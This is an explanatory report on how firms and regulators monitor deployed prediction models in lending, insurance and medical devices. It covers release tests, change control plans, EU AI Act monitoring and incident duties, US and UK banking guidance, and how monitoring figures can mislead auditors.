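*AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) presents release rules designed to catch such failures. The system retrains a model as new data arrive, tests each version on the same 4,067 patients, then approves it, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review or rejects it. In one test on a model that predicts sepsis, the researchers added 25,000 deliberately corrupted records, which made up just over half of the enlarged training set. The new version caught 43% of sepsis cases, down from 82% for the previous version, and the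 system rejected it. AUROC barely changed, from 0.919 to 0.912, so a rule based only on AUROC might have released the new version.

The system has a separate alarm for the version already in use, because rejecting a new model doesn't make the old one safe. In the test with corrupted records, the released model also failed on the new data, which left no version fit for use. The researchers designed these faults themselves and chose illustrative limits, so the test confirms that the rules respond as intended, but not that they would catch most real faults.

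A fixed test set can also lead the lender to reject a good correction. If the lender tests every version on old loans with a 4% default rate, the outdated model will look perfectly calibrated and a corrected model that predicts 5% will look wrong. The lender needs recent loans in the test as well.

### Running the new version silently

A firm can test a new version on current cases by running it alongside the old one. Both versions process the same inputs, but staff see and act on only the old version's answers.

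Suppose a hospital runs two versions of a scan reader on 10,000 scans, and they disagree on 300. Radiologists read those 300 and find that the new version was right on 200 and the old one on 100. The new version therefore made 100 fewer errors overall, because the two versions are either both right or both wrong on the scans where they agree.

The lender learns less from a silent run. It can see at once which applications the new version would decide differently, but it has to wait a year to learn which version was right. Even then, it will have outcomes only for loans that the old version approved. A silent run also can't show how staff will respond to new alerts or borrowers to new interest rates.

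The lender should therefore release the new version to a limited share of applications first, perhaps a tenth, and keep the old version ready to restore. It should record the alarm, the estimated harm, the cause, the remedies it rejected, the test results and who approved the release. It should keep the same record if it decides to change nothing, so that an auditor can later judge whether ignoring the warning was reasonable.

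### Why a correction can need new approval

An approval applies to the version that someone examined. The lender's validators approved a model with particular parameters, and even a simple recalibration changes its outputs. The lender can ask its own validators to examine the new version, but a device manufacturer may have to go back to a regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time, expects it to stay largely unchanged, and generally requires a further submission for changes that need review.

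Requiring reassessment for updates can discourage useful corrections. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* that the cost and paperwork of reassessment in the EU often lead manufacturers to sell devices with a static model.

The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, or PCCP. A manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to sell a device. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea for AI in 2019, and a 2022 law explicitly authorised the agency to accept such plans. Other regulators may follow. *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a guide for them that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum completed in August 2026.

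The current US guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is not binding. It recommends three parts, which the FDA's 2024 version explains in detail:

- In the *description of modifications*, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and how often it expects to make updates. It also states whether updates will be automatic and whether they will be the same at every site.
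- In the *modification protocol*, it explains how it will collect data and how it will retrain, test and release each new version. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- In the *impact assessment*, it weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Under the 2024 text, manufacturers should include only a few specific changes that they can test. A manufacturer that can't resolve a new version's test failure should record the result and not release the version. The FDA will consider automatic updates and suggests setting clear boundaries for them. It also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for rolling back an update, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither US nor EU rules specify what should trigger a rollback.

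Even an improvement can fall outside a plan. In one of the FDA's examples, a manufacturer has permission to retrain a patient monitor to reduce false alarms. The retrained model can also predict a patient's deterioration, which the old one couldn't. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation before it can advertise this ability, because the plan contained no method for testing it.

Manufacturers have already used such plans. Fibresolve is software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the updated version of Fibresolve had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity, and that its subgroup results could not be unacceptably worse than the previous version's.

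Most AI devices authorised by the FDA have no predetermined change control plan. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, examined 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4%) had a plan, as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity and say the barriers have not been identified. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two studies seem to have counted devices differently, since the first covers far more devices per year.

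### A threshold moved within agreed bounds

A hypothetical tool gives each head scan a score from 0 to 100 and flags scans above 50 as possible bleeding. At authorisation it caught 92% of bleeds. Its plan lets the manufacturer move the threshold to any value between 40 and 60 if the new version passes a test on recent scans. The test requires the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 88% for sensitivity and 85% for specificity.

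A hospital then buys new scanners whose images receive lower scores, so the tool misses more bleeds. One scan in ten shows bleeding.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed bleeds per 1,000 scans | False alarms per 1,000 scans | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% | 94% | 16 | 54 | Sensitivity too low |
| 45 | 91% | 90% | 9 | 90 | Passes |
| 35 | 96% | 80% | 4 | 180 | Outside the plan, and specificity too low |

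The manufacturer tests the threshold of 45 on 4,000 scans, 400 of which show bleeding. Sensitivity is 91%, with an interval from about 88.2% to 93.8%, so the change just passes. With 1,000 scans and the same sensitivity, the lower end would be about 85.4% and the change would fail. The manufacturer therefore has to collect enough scans before it can use the plan.

Comparing each version only with the previous one could hide a slow decline, as with the lender's default rate. The FDA therefore recommends also comparing each version with the original.

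The manufacturer could release the threshold of 45 in the United States without a new submission, but it would probably need one for a threshold of 35. It would probably also need one for the threshold of 45 if it had changed how it decides which scans really show bleeding. In a similar FDA example, a manufacturer makes a planned change to ventilator software but can't use the reference standard specified in its plan.

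### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU?

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to show, through a *conformity assessment*, that the systems meet its requirements. A later change is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose.

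A substantial modification requires a new assessment under Article 43(4), but changes that the provider defined in advance and documented are exempt. Moving the scan tool's threshold to 45 could be exempt. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, the Act doesn't specify how much detail the provider must give. It is therefore unclear whether a permitted range of 40 to 60 would be enough, or whether the documents would also need the test method and pass marks.

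Even if an update to a medical device is exempt under the AI Act, it may still count as a significant change under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and need reassessment. The European Commission proposed adding change control plans to the regulation in December 2025, but Freyer and colleagues describe the proposal as still going through the legislative process in August 2026.

### Approving changes before their effects are known

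One objection to these plans is that a regulator permits a change before anyone knows what it will do. The FDA acknowledges part of this problem, as it considers most changes to a device's indications for use (the conditions and patients it is for) too difficult to assess in advance.

Defenders can reply that the regulator approves a test in advance and only versions that pass it can reach patients. Waiting also puts patients at risk. At a hospital that does 10,000 scans a month, leaving the threshold at 50 instead of lowering it to 45 would mean 70 more missed bleeds every month.

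This reply is convincing only if the test is sound and the manufacturer runs it honestly. When the manufacturer next applies, the FDA does not intend to re-review whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate. A manufacturer could also keep testing new versions until one passes. A version whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has about a 2.5% chance of passing the scan tool's sensitivity test. If the manufacturer tests 20 such versions independently, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. An inspector therefore needs to see the failed tests as well as the successful one.

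Freyer and colleagues criticise the plans for nearly the opposite reason. They argue that manufacturers of innovative devices often can't anticipate the changes they will need, and that plans don't accommodate systems that keep learning from new data. But broader plans would strengthen the first objection, because a regulator can't judge whether a test suits a change that nobody has described yet.

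## What do regulators require after deployment?

Change control plans and the rules on substantial modification apply when a firm alters a system. If the lender leaves its locked model unchanged while the default rate rises to 5%, neither applies, so any duty to notice the problem has to come from monitoring rules.

Regulatory documents differ in how binding they are. A firm that breaks a binding rule can be fined or ordered to act. Guidance describes what a supervisor considers good practice, and a firm can usually manage the risk in another way. Requests for comment and discussion papers impose no duties, although they may lead to some later.

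### US banks set their own schedule

From 2011 the main US guidance on models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, issued it in parallel. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which recommends validating a model before its first use. In a bulletin issued the same day, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC also withdrew several older documents, including its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

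SR 26-2 covers two kinds of work that continue once a model is in use. In ongoing monitoring, a bank checks whether the model still performs as expected when products, clients, data or markets change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's outputs with real results. At the lender, monitoring could reveal that more applicants were self-employed, and outcomes analysis would show that 5% of borrowers defaulted when the model predicted 4%. If the gap persists and exceeds the bank's own threshold, the agencies suggest that adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding the model may be warranted. If the lender had set its threshold at two percentage points, it could leave the model as it is, because the gap is only one point.

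The right frequency for monitoring reports depends on the kind of model, the arrival of new data or modelling methods, and the model's *materiality*. Materiality combines exposure (how much the bank's decisions depend on the model) with the model's purpose. A bank may do little more than list an immaterial model and watch for changes that would make it material. The lender's default model is material because it affects every personal loan. New outcomes arrive every month, so a monthly comparison is a natural choice. In the earlier comparison of annual, monthly and live checks, monthly checks also prevented most of the avoidable defaults.

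SR 11-7 said that banks should review each model at least once a year to check whether it was working as intended. SR 26-2 sets no minimum interval. The OCC had already told small banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual validation.

The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. If the lender is a US bank and its 120,000 new loans a year average $10,000 and are repaid over three years, it has at most $3.6 billion in outstanding loans and is well below that size. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank with significant exposure to model risk, for instance because it uses many models or complex ones. A bank that relies on one model for all its personal loans could arguably qualify, but the bank or an examiner would have to make that judgment.

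### What "no supervisory criticism" means

The agencies state that SR 26-2 contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, however, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. The OCC's bulletin repeats the promise without the footnote, so a banker who reads only the bulletin could overestimate the protection.

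Suppose an examiner discovers that the lender has never compared predicted with actual defaults. The examiner can't criticise the lender merely for departing from SR 26-2, and has to show that the omission is unsafe or unlawful. That is difficult at a 5% default rate, because the lender still earns 350,000 a month, but much easier at 6%, when it loses 180,000 a month. So the examiner's case is weakest early on, when comparing predictions with outcomes would help most.

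The agencies defend their approach by arguing that a practice can suit one bank and be ineffective at another. The law firm Davis Polk describes the approach as more principles-based than the earlier guidance. A good argument for this flexibility is that the best interval between checks depends on how soon informative data arrive. An annual rule would be too slow to catch a broken data feed and pointless for a model whose outcomes take three years to appear. Flexibility also lets a bank focus its analysts on the models that could do the most damage.

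The drawback is that the guidance no longer sets even a minimum review frequency. Requiring a yearly review was crude, but an examiner could verify compliance by checking a date. Under SR 26-2, the examiner has to judge whether the bank's chosen frequency suits the model, which requires more expertise. A bank that monitors too little can also defend itself by calling the model less material than it is.

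SR 26-2 excludes generative AI and agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers conventional machine learning models. At the lender, the guidance would apply to the loan-default model but not to the assistant that answers borrowers' questions and changes payment dates. The agencies add that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance, so the exclusion doesn't permit banks to leave them unmonitored. In April 2026 the agencies also planned to request information on model risk, particularly on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. That request would gather views but would not itself provide guidance on the excluded tools.

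Other US law does require lenders to recheck some credit models. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender may use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that meets certain statistical conditions, including periodic revalidation. The regulation doesn't specify how often lenders must revalidate. It also doesn't require revalidation from lenders that don't use age, even if their models have the same errors.

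### British banks and American insurers

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks in the UK, published principles for managing model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23. The principles took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models. A supervisory statement sets out what the PRA expects and is not itself a rule.

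SS1/23 distinguishes *performance monitoring*, which checks whether a model in use still performs as intended, from *periodic revalidation*, in which independent validators examine the model again. Banks sort their models into tiers and give those in higher tiers closer and more frequent attention. The PRA also expects each bank to make a named senior manager accountable for its overall management of model risk, which gives the supervisor someone to question when monitoring fails.

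The British definition of a model is broader than the American one. SR 26-2 defines a model as something that turns input data into quantitative estimates. The PRA also includes systems with qualitative outputs, which can include an assistant's written answers. British banks so have less reason to treat generative AI as outside their model risk framework, but the PRA did not write its principles with chatbots in mind, and they don't explain how to measure the accuracy of free text.

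The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which US state insurance regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. More than 20 states have since issued it to insurers, some with changes. In the bulletin, regulators remind insurers that existing laws, such as those against unfair trade practices, also apply to decisions made with AI. They expect each insurer to maintain a written programme for its AI systems, covering them from design to retirement.

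The insurance bulletin defines *model drift* as a decline in performance over time because the data or their statistical properties have changed. Insurers should assess drift where appropriate, but the bulletin sets no interval, indicator or limit. Regulators normally see the results only if they ask for them during an investigation or examination. An insurer that priced policies with an outdated model could go years without showing anyone outside the firm how well its predictions matched its claims. If the model produced unlawful prices, the regulator would act under the underlying insurance law.

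### US device makers must report harm

US medical device law relies much more on reports of individual events. When a manufacturer learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, it generally has 30 calendar days to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The deadline falls to five working days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and to report a serious injury to the manufacturer. Many of these reports are published in a public database.

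These duties are binding, but they begin only once someone has noticed an event and connected it to the device. For example, a hospital might use the tool that looks for bleeding in head scans on 10,000 scans a month, of which 1,000 show bleeding. If the tool's sensitivity falls from 92% to 84%, missed bleeds double from 80 to 160 a month. A doctor who discovers one can't tell whether it is one of the usual 80 or the additional 80, so reports of single events may not reveal the decline.

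The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* identifies the same weakness in the reporting form, which has categories for malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The letter suggests adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the patients in the training data and those the device serves. This would make drift easier to record, but a hospital could complete the new fields only if it had already measured both.

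Manufacturers must also maintain a quality system, which includes handling complaints and correcting faults. For some higher-risk devices, the FDA can also order a study after release. Neither duty requires manufacturers to track the accuracy of every AI device. The US Government Accountability Office's *FDA Has Begun Building an Active Postmarket Surveillance System* (2024) reported that the FDA had taken steps towards *active surveillance*, which means analysing sources such as health records and insurance claims for problems that nobody has reported. That effort covers all kinds of medical devices, from surgical masks to pacemakers.

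### The FDA asks how to monitor AI

In September 2025 the FDA requested public comment on measuring the performance of AI devices in actual use. It asked which indicators people used, where the data came from, what triggered a closer look and how they responded. The request did not propose any new obligation.

MedTech Dive reports that device companies and their lobbying groups asked the FDA to rely on existing quality measures and a risk-based approach, and opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every AI device. AdvaMed, a trade group, argued that existing quality rules already provide robust surveillance. It warned that duplicative or prescriptive requirements could harm patient safety and innovation.

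The American Hospital Association also favours a risk-based approach, but would accept new duties for manufacturers. It suggests that the FDA could require anything from periodic revalidation to ongoing surveillance, depending on a device's classification. Such monitoring would spare hospitals some of the work, while manufacturers would bear the cost. This helps explain why two groups that both endorse "risk-based" monitoring can disagree about whether to make it compulsory.

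In *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a proposal from the think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman (2025) suggests that the FDA concentrate its monitoring on devices whose outputs are both unpredictable and capable of causing meaningful harm to patients. General safety processes would be enough for the rest. This would save effort on devices such as a tool that sorts images for later review and rarely affects treatment.

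Coleman's filter depends on what counts as unpredictable. The kidney injury models tested at US veterans' hospitals were locked, so the same inputs always produced the same answer, but the regression models among them still increasingly overestimated risk. A regulator that looked only at whether the software behaved consistently would exempt models like these. The filter would work better if the test also covered how quickly the patients, equipment and treatments around a device were likely to change.

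The FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* describes an ongoing research programme to detect changes in the inputs of AI devices, monitor their outputs and understand why their performance changes. That this research is unfinished supports industry's argument that a detailed universal rule would be premature. It is a weaker argument against requiring manufacturers to choose and justify their own indicators, since they can do this before researchers agree on the best method.

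In August 2026 the FDA followed its request with a discussion paper on generative AI. Like the request, the paper creates no duties. ECRI, the patient safety organisation whose reporting network now accepts reports of AI errors, has reportedly received a contract to build a surveillance system for AI devices. Such a contract would oblige ECRI to deliver the system, but would not by itself oblige hospitals to supply data. ECRI's existing network has depended on voluntary reports since 1972. ECRI keeps these reports confidential, so it can learn of problems that staff might hesitate to put in a public database.

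### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act sets the most extensive monitoring duties of these regimes. These duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, set prices for life and health insurance, or serve as safety components of certain medical devices. The Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses it. A lender in the EU that built its own default model would be both. If it bought the model, the vendor would normally be the provider.

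Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to set up a post-market monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. They must collect and analyse performance data "actively and systematically" throughout the system's life, so waiting for complaints would not be enough. They must also use the data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The Act defines the purpose of monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act). Its explanatory text also gives systems that continue to learn after release as a reason for monitoring (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu).

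The provider must base this work on a written plan, which forms part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to prescribe a template for the plan in a binding implementing act. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the Commission must now adopt guidance that includes a template by 2 September 2027. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this template as voluntary. The plan remains compulsory, but providers will have more freedom over its form. Two lenders with the same kind of model could submit plans with different indicators and intervals, and an authority would find those plans harder to compare.

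A vendor that sells a model for predicting defaults may also lack the data it needs, because only the lender learns who repays. Article 26 requires the lender, as deployer, to monitor a high-risk system according to the vendor's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the vendor, but this doesn't clearly entitle the vendor to a monthly file of defaults. The vendor should therefore secure the data in its contract and state in its instructions what the lender needs to measure. If the lender has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the vendor and the authority without undue delay and suspend use.

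The Act lets banks and insurers that already follow EU rules on internal governance integrate their Article 72 monitoring into those arrangements if doing so gives equivalent protection. As deployers, they meet the duty to monitor by complying with the relevant financial rules. This avoids duplicate reporting, although a bank's existing rules may focus more on its own losses than on unfair treatment of applicants.

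### Six months of logs and a 12-month wait

High-risk systems must automatically record events while they operate. These logs should help identify risks, support the provider's monitoring and let deployers check how the system runs. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

The six-month minimum is too short for the lender, which learns only after 12 months whether a loan defaulted. If it deleted the log at six months, its accounts might still show the loan and the final decision, but not the model's estimate, the version that made it or the inputs at the time. Rules on financial records may require longer storage. Even if they don't, the lender needs to keep these records for more than a year to compare predictions with outcomes.

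Article 12 requires that systems be able to record events, but it does not require anyone to analyse the records. A system whose logs nobody reads would satisfy this rule, though perhaps not the duty to monitor.

### Which incidents must a provider report?

Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents* to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act lists the outcomes that count:

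- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later.

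The lender's rise in defaults from 4% to 5% costs it 530,000 a month but would probably not be a serious incident, because nobody has died and a firm's lending losses don't fit easily under harm to property. The lender would have a much stronger reason to report if the model unlawfully refused applicants from one ethnic group, because EU law protects people against such discrimination. The incident rule would cover only part of what the lender needs to monitor, and the rest would depend on Article 72.

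Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance* reproduces provisions that restrict Article 73 reports on medical devices to breaches of fundamental rights. Medical device law already requires manufacturers to report serious harm to health, so one faulty device could lead to reports under two laws, each covering a different kind of harm. The same restriction applies to providers of other high-risk systems if EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on them.

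After an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. A lender that retrains its model automatically could break this rule by accident, because software that replaces the parameters overnight without keeping a copy may destroy the evidence before anyone has decided whether to report. The lender needs to store every version it has used and be able to pause the retraining.

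The recipient of a report also depends on the system. For banks, it will usually be the national financial supervisor. The amended Act gives the Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose model from the same provider and those that form part of very large online platforms. Providers of these systems report serious incidents to the AI Office. The first group excludes systems related to regulated products, such as medical devices, and many systems that financial institutions provide, so the change will matter little to most banks and device makers.

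Authorities can demand corrective measures and, where necessary, remove a system from the market. Member states set the penalties, which may include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. In July 2026 some countries had yet to appoint the authorities that would enforce these duties, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Commission had also not published its final guidance on incident reports. It had opened a consultation on a draft in September 2025, a month after the guidance was due.

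### When do Articles 72 and 73 begin to bind?

The July 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were late. The amended text, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they must meet and most duties of providers and deployers. These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The amendment's effect on monitoring is less clear.

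Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes that the Act still applies from 2 August 2026 wherever the law sets no other date. On a literal reading, both articles already apply. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, adopts this reading for the products in Section A of Annex I and describes the amendment as bringing their monitoring duties forward. The original Act had delayed both the classification of these products and the "corresponding obligations" until August 2027, and the amendment dropped that broader wording.

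Official bodies give later dates. According to a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, titled *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, incident reporting starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the others. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the same two dates for obligations on high-risk systems in general, but doesn't discuss Articles 72 and 73 separately.

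In practice, the rest of the Act supports the later dates. Both articles concern high-risk systems, but the rules that define such systems do not yet apply. Article 72 requires providers to evaluate compliance with requirements that are also postponed. The rules on logs and deployers' duties, which would supply much of the evidence, are postponed too.

Article 111(2) is an even stronger reason, because it exempts high-risk systems that were already on sale or in use before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless their design changes significantly from that date onwards. If the phrase refers to the postponed dates, every credit-scoring system in use before 2 December 2027 is exempt for now, even from articles that have formally started. That is the natural reading for high-risk systems, though it is open to dispute because some other parts of Chapter III began to apply earlier.

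| The lender's model | When Articles 72 and 73 bind on this reading |
|---|---|
| In use from March 2027, with no significant design change | They don't |
| In use from March 2027, significantly redesigned in March 2028 | From the redesign |
| In use from March 2028 | From the first day of use |

The Commission's online answer on older systems still gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off, which doesn't match this table. Under that cut-off, a model that entered use in March 2027 would count as new. The amended law should prevail over a web page, but a cautious lender would prepare for December 2027 either way.

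The original Act's explanatory text treats a significant change as essentially the same as a substantial modification. Under the exemption, a lender that leaves an outdated model alone can stay outside the monitoring duties indefinitely, while one that redesigns the model to correct it may become subject to them. As a result, the models most likely to have drifted since validation are among those that the AI Act gives lenders the least reason to check. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems have not changed.

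Articles 72 and 73 have therefore formally applied since August 2026, but they probably place no practical duty on an ordinary bank or device maker until the postponed dates. The Commission could remove much of the doubt by stating its view in the final guidance on incident reports, though only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the matter.

### Does any regime demand real-time indicators?

| Regime | Force | Who must do what | How often | Who sees the results | What can follow from failure |
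|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2, US banks | Guidance | Banks monitor models and compare outputs with outcomes | Depends on the model, new data and materiality | The bank, and examiners who review it | Action only for unlawful, unsafe or unsound practices |
| SS1/23, UK banks | Supervisory expectations | Banks monitor performance and revalidate models | More often for higher tiers | Senior managers and the PRA | Supervisory pressure to fix weaknesses |
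| Insurance bulletin, US states | Guidance on existing law | Insurers manage AI risks and assess drift | No fixed interval | The insurer, and regulators who ask | Action under insurance law |
| FDA event reports | Binding | Manufacturers and hospitals report certain harms; manufacturers also report malfunctions | After an event, usually within 10 working days or 30 calendar days | The FDA and often the public | Enforcement against the firm |
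| AI Act, Article 72 | Binding, with the doubt about timing | Providers collect and analyse performance data | Throughout the system's life, at no fixed interval | The provider, and authorities that ask | Corrective measures or penalties |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Binding, with the same doubt | Providers report serious incidents | Within 2, 10 or 15 days of awareness | The responsible authority | Corrective measures or penalties |

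None of these regimes requires a bank, insurer or device maker to calculate performance indicators in real time, daily or monthly. New York City's rule on hiring tools requires an audit every year, but that is periodic verification rather than continuous monitoring.

The AI Act's wording comes closest to requiring continuous monitoring. It requires automatic logs and refers to evaluating "continuous compliance", which in context means that a system must keep meeting the requirements throughout its life. This doesn't require a live dashboard. A provider could evaluate compliance every month or quarter, as long as the schedule was proportionate to the risk.

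The reporting deadlines are short, but they start only when a firm learns of an incident, so they don't limit how long it may take to find one. Suppose the lender's model starts to refuse one ethnic group unlawfully. The change would show up in the approval figures almost at once, but the lender examines them only once a year. On average, it would discover the problem after six months. If it then took the 15 days that Article 73 allows for reporting, the authority would hear about the problem roughly 198 days after it began.

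An authority could use Article 72 to challenge the first six months, arguing that an annual check is not active or proportionate when the figures are available every day and discrimination could affect thousands of applicants. The lender could better defend an annual check of its default rate, which it can't know for 12 months. The Commission could use its template to ask providers when the data for each indicator arrive and why the chosen interval between checks is short enough.

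## Who checks the monitoring itself?

An authority that asks a lender about its monitoring will usually see figures that the lender calculated itself. Those figures can look normal while the model is failing. Suppose that 500 of one month's 10,000 loans have defaulted, so the true rate is 5% and the model predicted 4%. The dashboard could still show no problem for any of these reasons:

| Problem | What happens at the lender | What the dashboard shows |
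|---|---|---|
| Badly chosen measure | The indicator tracks the model's average prediction instead of actual defaults | 4% |
| Moved baseline | An analyst raises the expected rate from 4% to 5% | 5%, as expected |
| Excluded cases | The credit team removes 104 defaulted loans as suspected fraud | 396 of 9,896 loans, or 4% |
| Broken data feed | A payment processor that handles a fifth of the loans stops reporting defaults, and the software counts its loans as repaid | 400 of 10,000 loans, or 4% |
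| Staff work to the number | Staff give payment holidays to 100 struggling borrowers, who then default after the 12-month cut-off | 400 of 10,000 loans, or 4% |

A lender can do all of this honestly. It may have good reason to separate fraud from ordinary default, because a model of people's ability to repay isn't designed to catch false identities. A payment holiday can also be good for the borrower. But if the 4% from validation included fraud, leaving fraud out later makes the comparison misleading.

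### How staff met a waiting-time target on paper

In one well-documented case, staff at hospitals for US veterans gamed an indicator. The Department of Veterans Affairs aimed to provide primary care appointments within 14 days, and waiting times counted towards managers' awards and pay. In May 2014 the department's inspector general published interim findings on its hospital system in Phoenix, Arizona. Inspectors checked the first primary care appointments of 226 veterans. The average wait was 24 days in the official data, but the inspectors found it was 115. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting for an appointment but were not on the official waiting list.

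The official waiting time depended on dates that staff typed in. In one practice the inspectors described, staff found the next free appointment and entered its date as the one the patient had wanted, which reduced the recorded wait to zero.

An AI system's logs are harder to falsify this way because software records the time and content of each prediction. But people often still supply the outcomes used to score those predictions. Loan officers may decide when to classify a loan as defaulted, and clinicians decide which diagnosis to record. A lender would recreate the Phoenix incentive if it tied the bonus of its head of credit risk to the gap between predicted and recorded defaults.

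With AI, developers can also inflate an indicator without meaning to. Suppose they build 50 versions of an assistant, each of which answers 90% of questions correctly, and release the one that scores best on 400 test questions. If the versions' errors are independent, luck alone will raise the winner's score to about 93%. The Phoenix findings show why an auditor should go back to the original records, though they don't show how often teams that monitor AI systems manipulate their figures.

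### Who runs, who challenges and who audits

Banks commonly divide responsibility for a model among three groups, often called the three lines of defence. At the lender, the head of credit risk leads the team that runs the model and its monitoring. A separate risk function, which includes the validators, challenges that team's decisions. Internal audit examines the work of both and reports to the board.

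| Task | Credit team | Risk function | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing indicators and limits | Proposes them and gives reasons | Tests the reasons and can refuse | Checks that the challenge was genuine |
| Responding to an alarm | Finds the cause and acts | Questions the diagnosis and can demand limits on the model's use | Traces a sample of alarms to decisions |
| Moving a baseline or excluding cases | Requests the change | Approves or rejects it and records why | Recalculates the indicator with and without the change |

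The Federal Reserve uses the term *effective challenge* for critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and influence to bring about change. A junior validator who finds the 104 excluded loans but can't get the credit team to restore them lacks that influence.

The US banking agencies also consider the rigour of a review more important than a bank's organisation chart. This helps small banks that can't afford a separate department for each role. However, rigour takes longer to assess than an organisation chart. To judge whether a validator really challenged a colleague, an examiner has to read their correspondence and check what changed as a result.

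Internal auditors can lose their independence if they help design or run the monitoring they later audit. Suppose the credit team asks an auditor how to treat suspected fraud, and the auditor writes a rule excluding it from the default rate. A year later, the same auditor has to judge whether that rate is reliable. Criticising the exclusion would mean admitting a mistake, and the auditor may not even think to question it. A similar problem arises if auditors receive the monitor's alarms and decide which ones matter, because they would be reviewing their own decisions when they later audit missed alarms.

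Keeping auditors away from the design has a drawback, because they may be the first to see that an indicator will be impossible to check. An auditor can reasonably point out that the lender needs to keep the original inputs, as long as someone else chooses the measure and its limits. In its professional standards, the Institute of Internal Auditors presumes that auditors lack objectivity about an activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. The lender should wait longer than that before letting the auditor review their own fraud rule, because the first outcomes under the rule are only just arriving after 12 months.

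### Four ways to test a monitor

Waltersdorfer and colleagues define *auditability* as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant records that answer specific audit questions. In their project on environmental permits, those records included version numbers, timestamps, the system's confidence in each answer and users' corrections. With similar records, the lender's auditor can run four tests.

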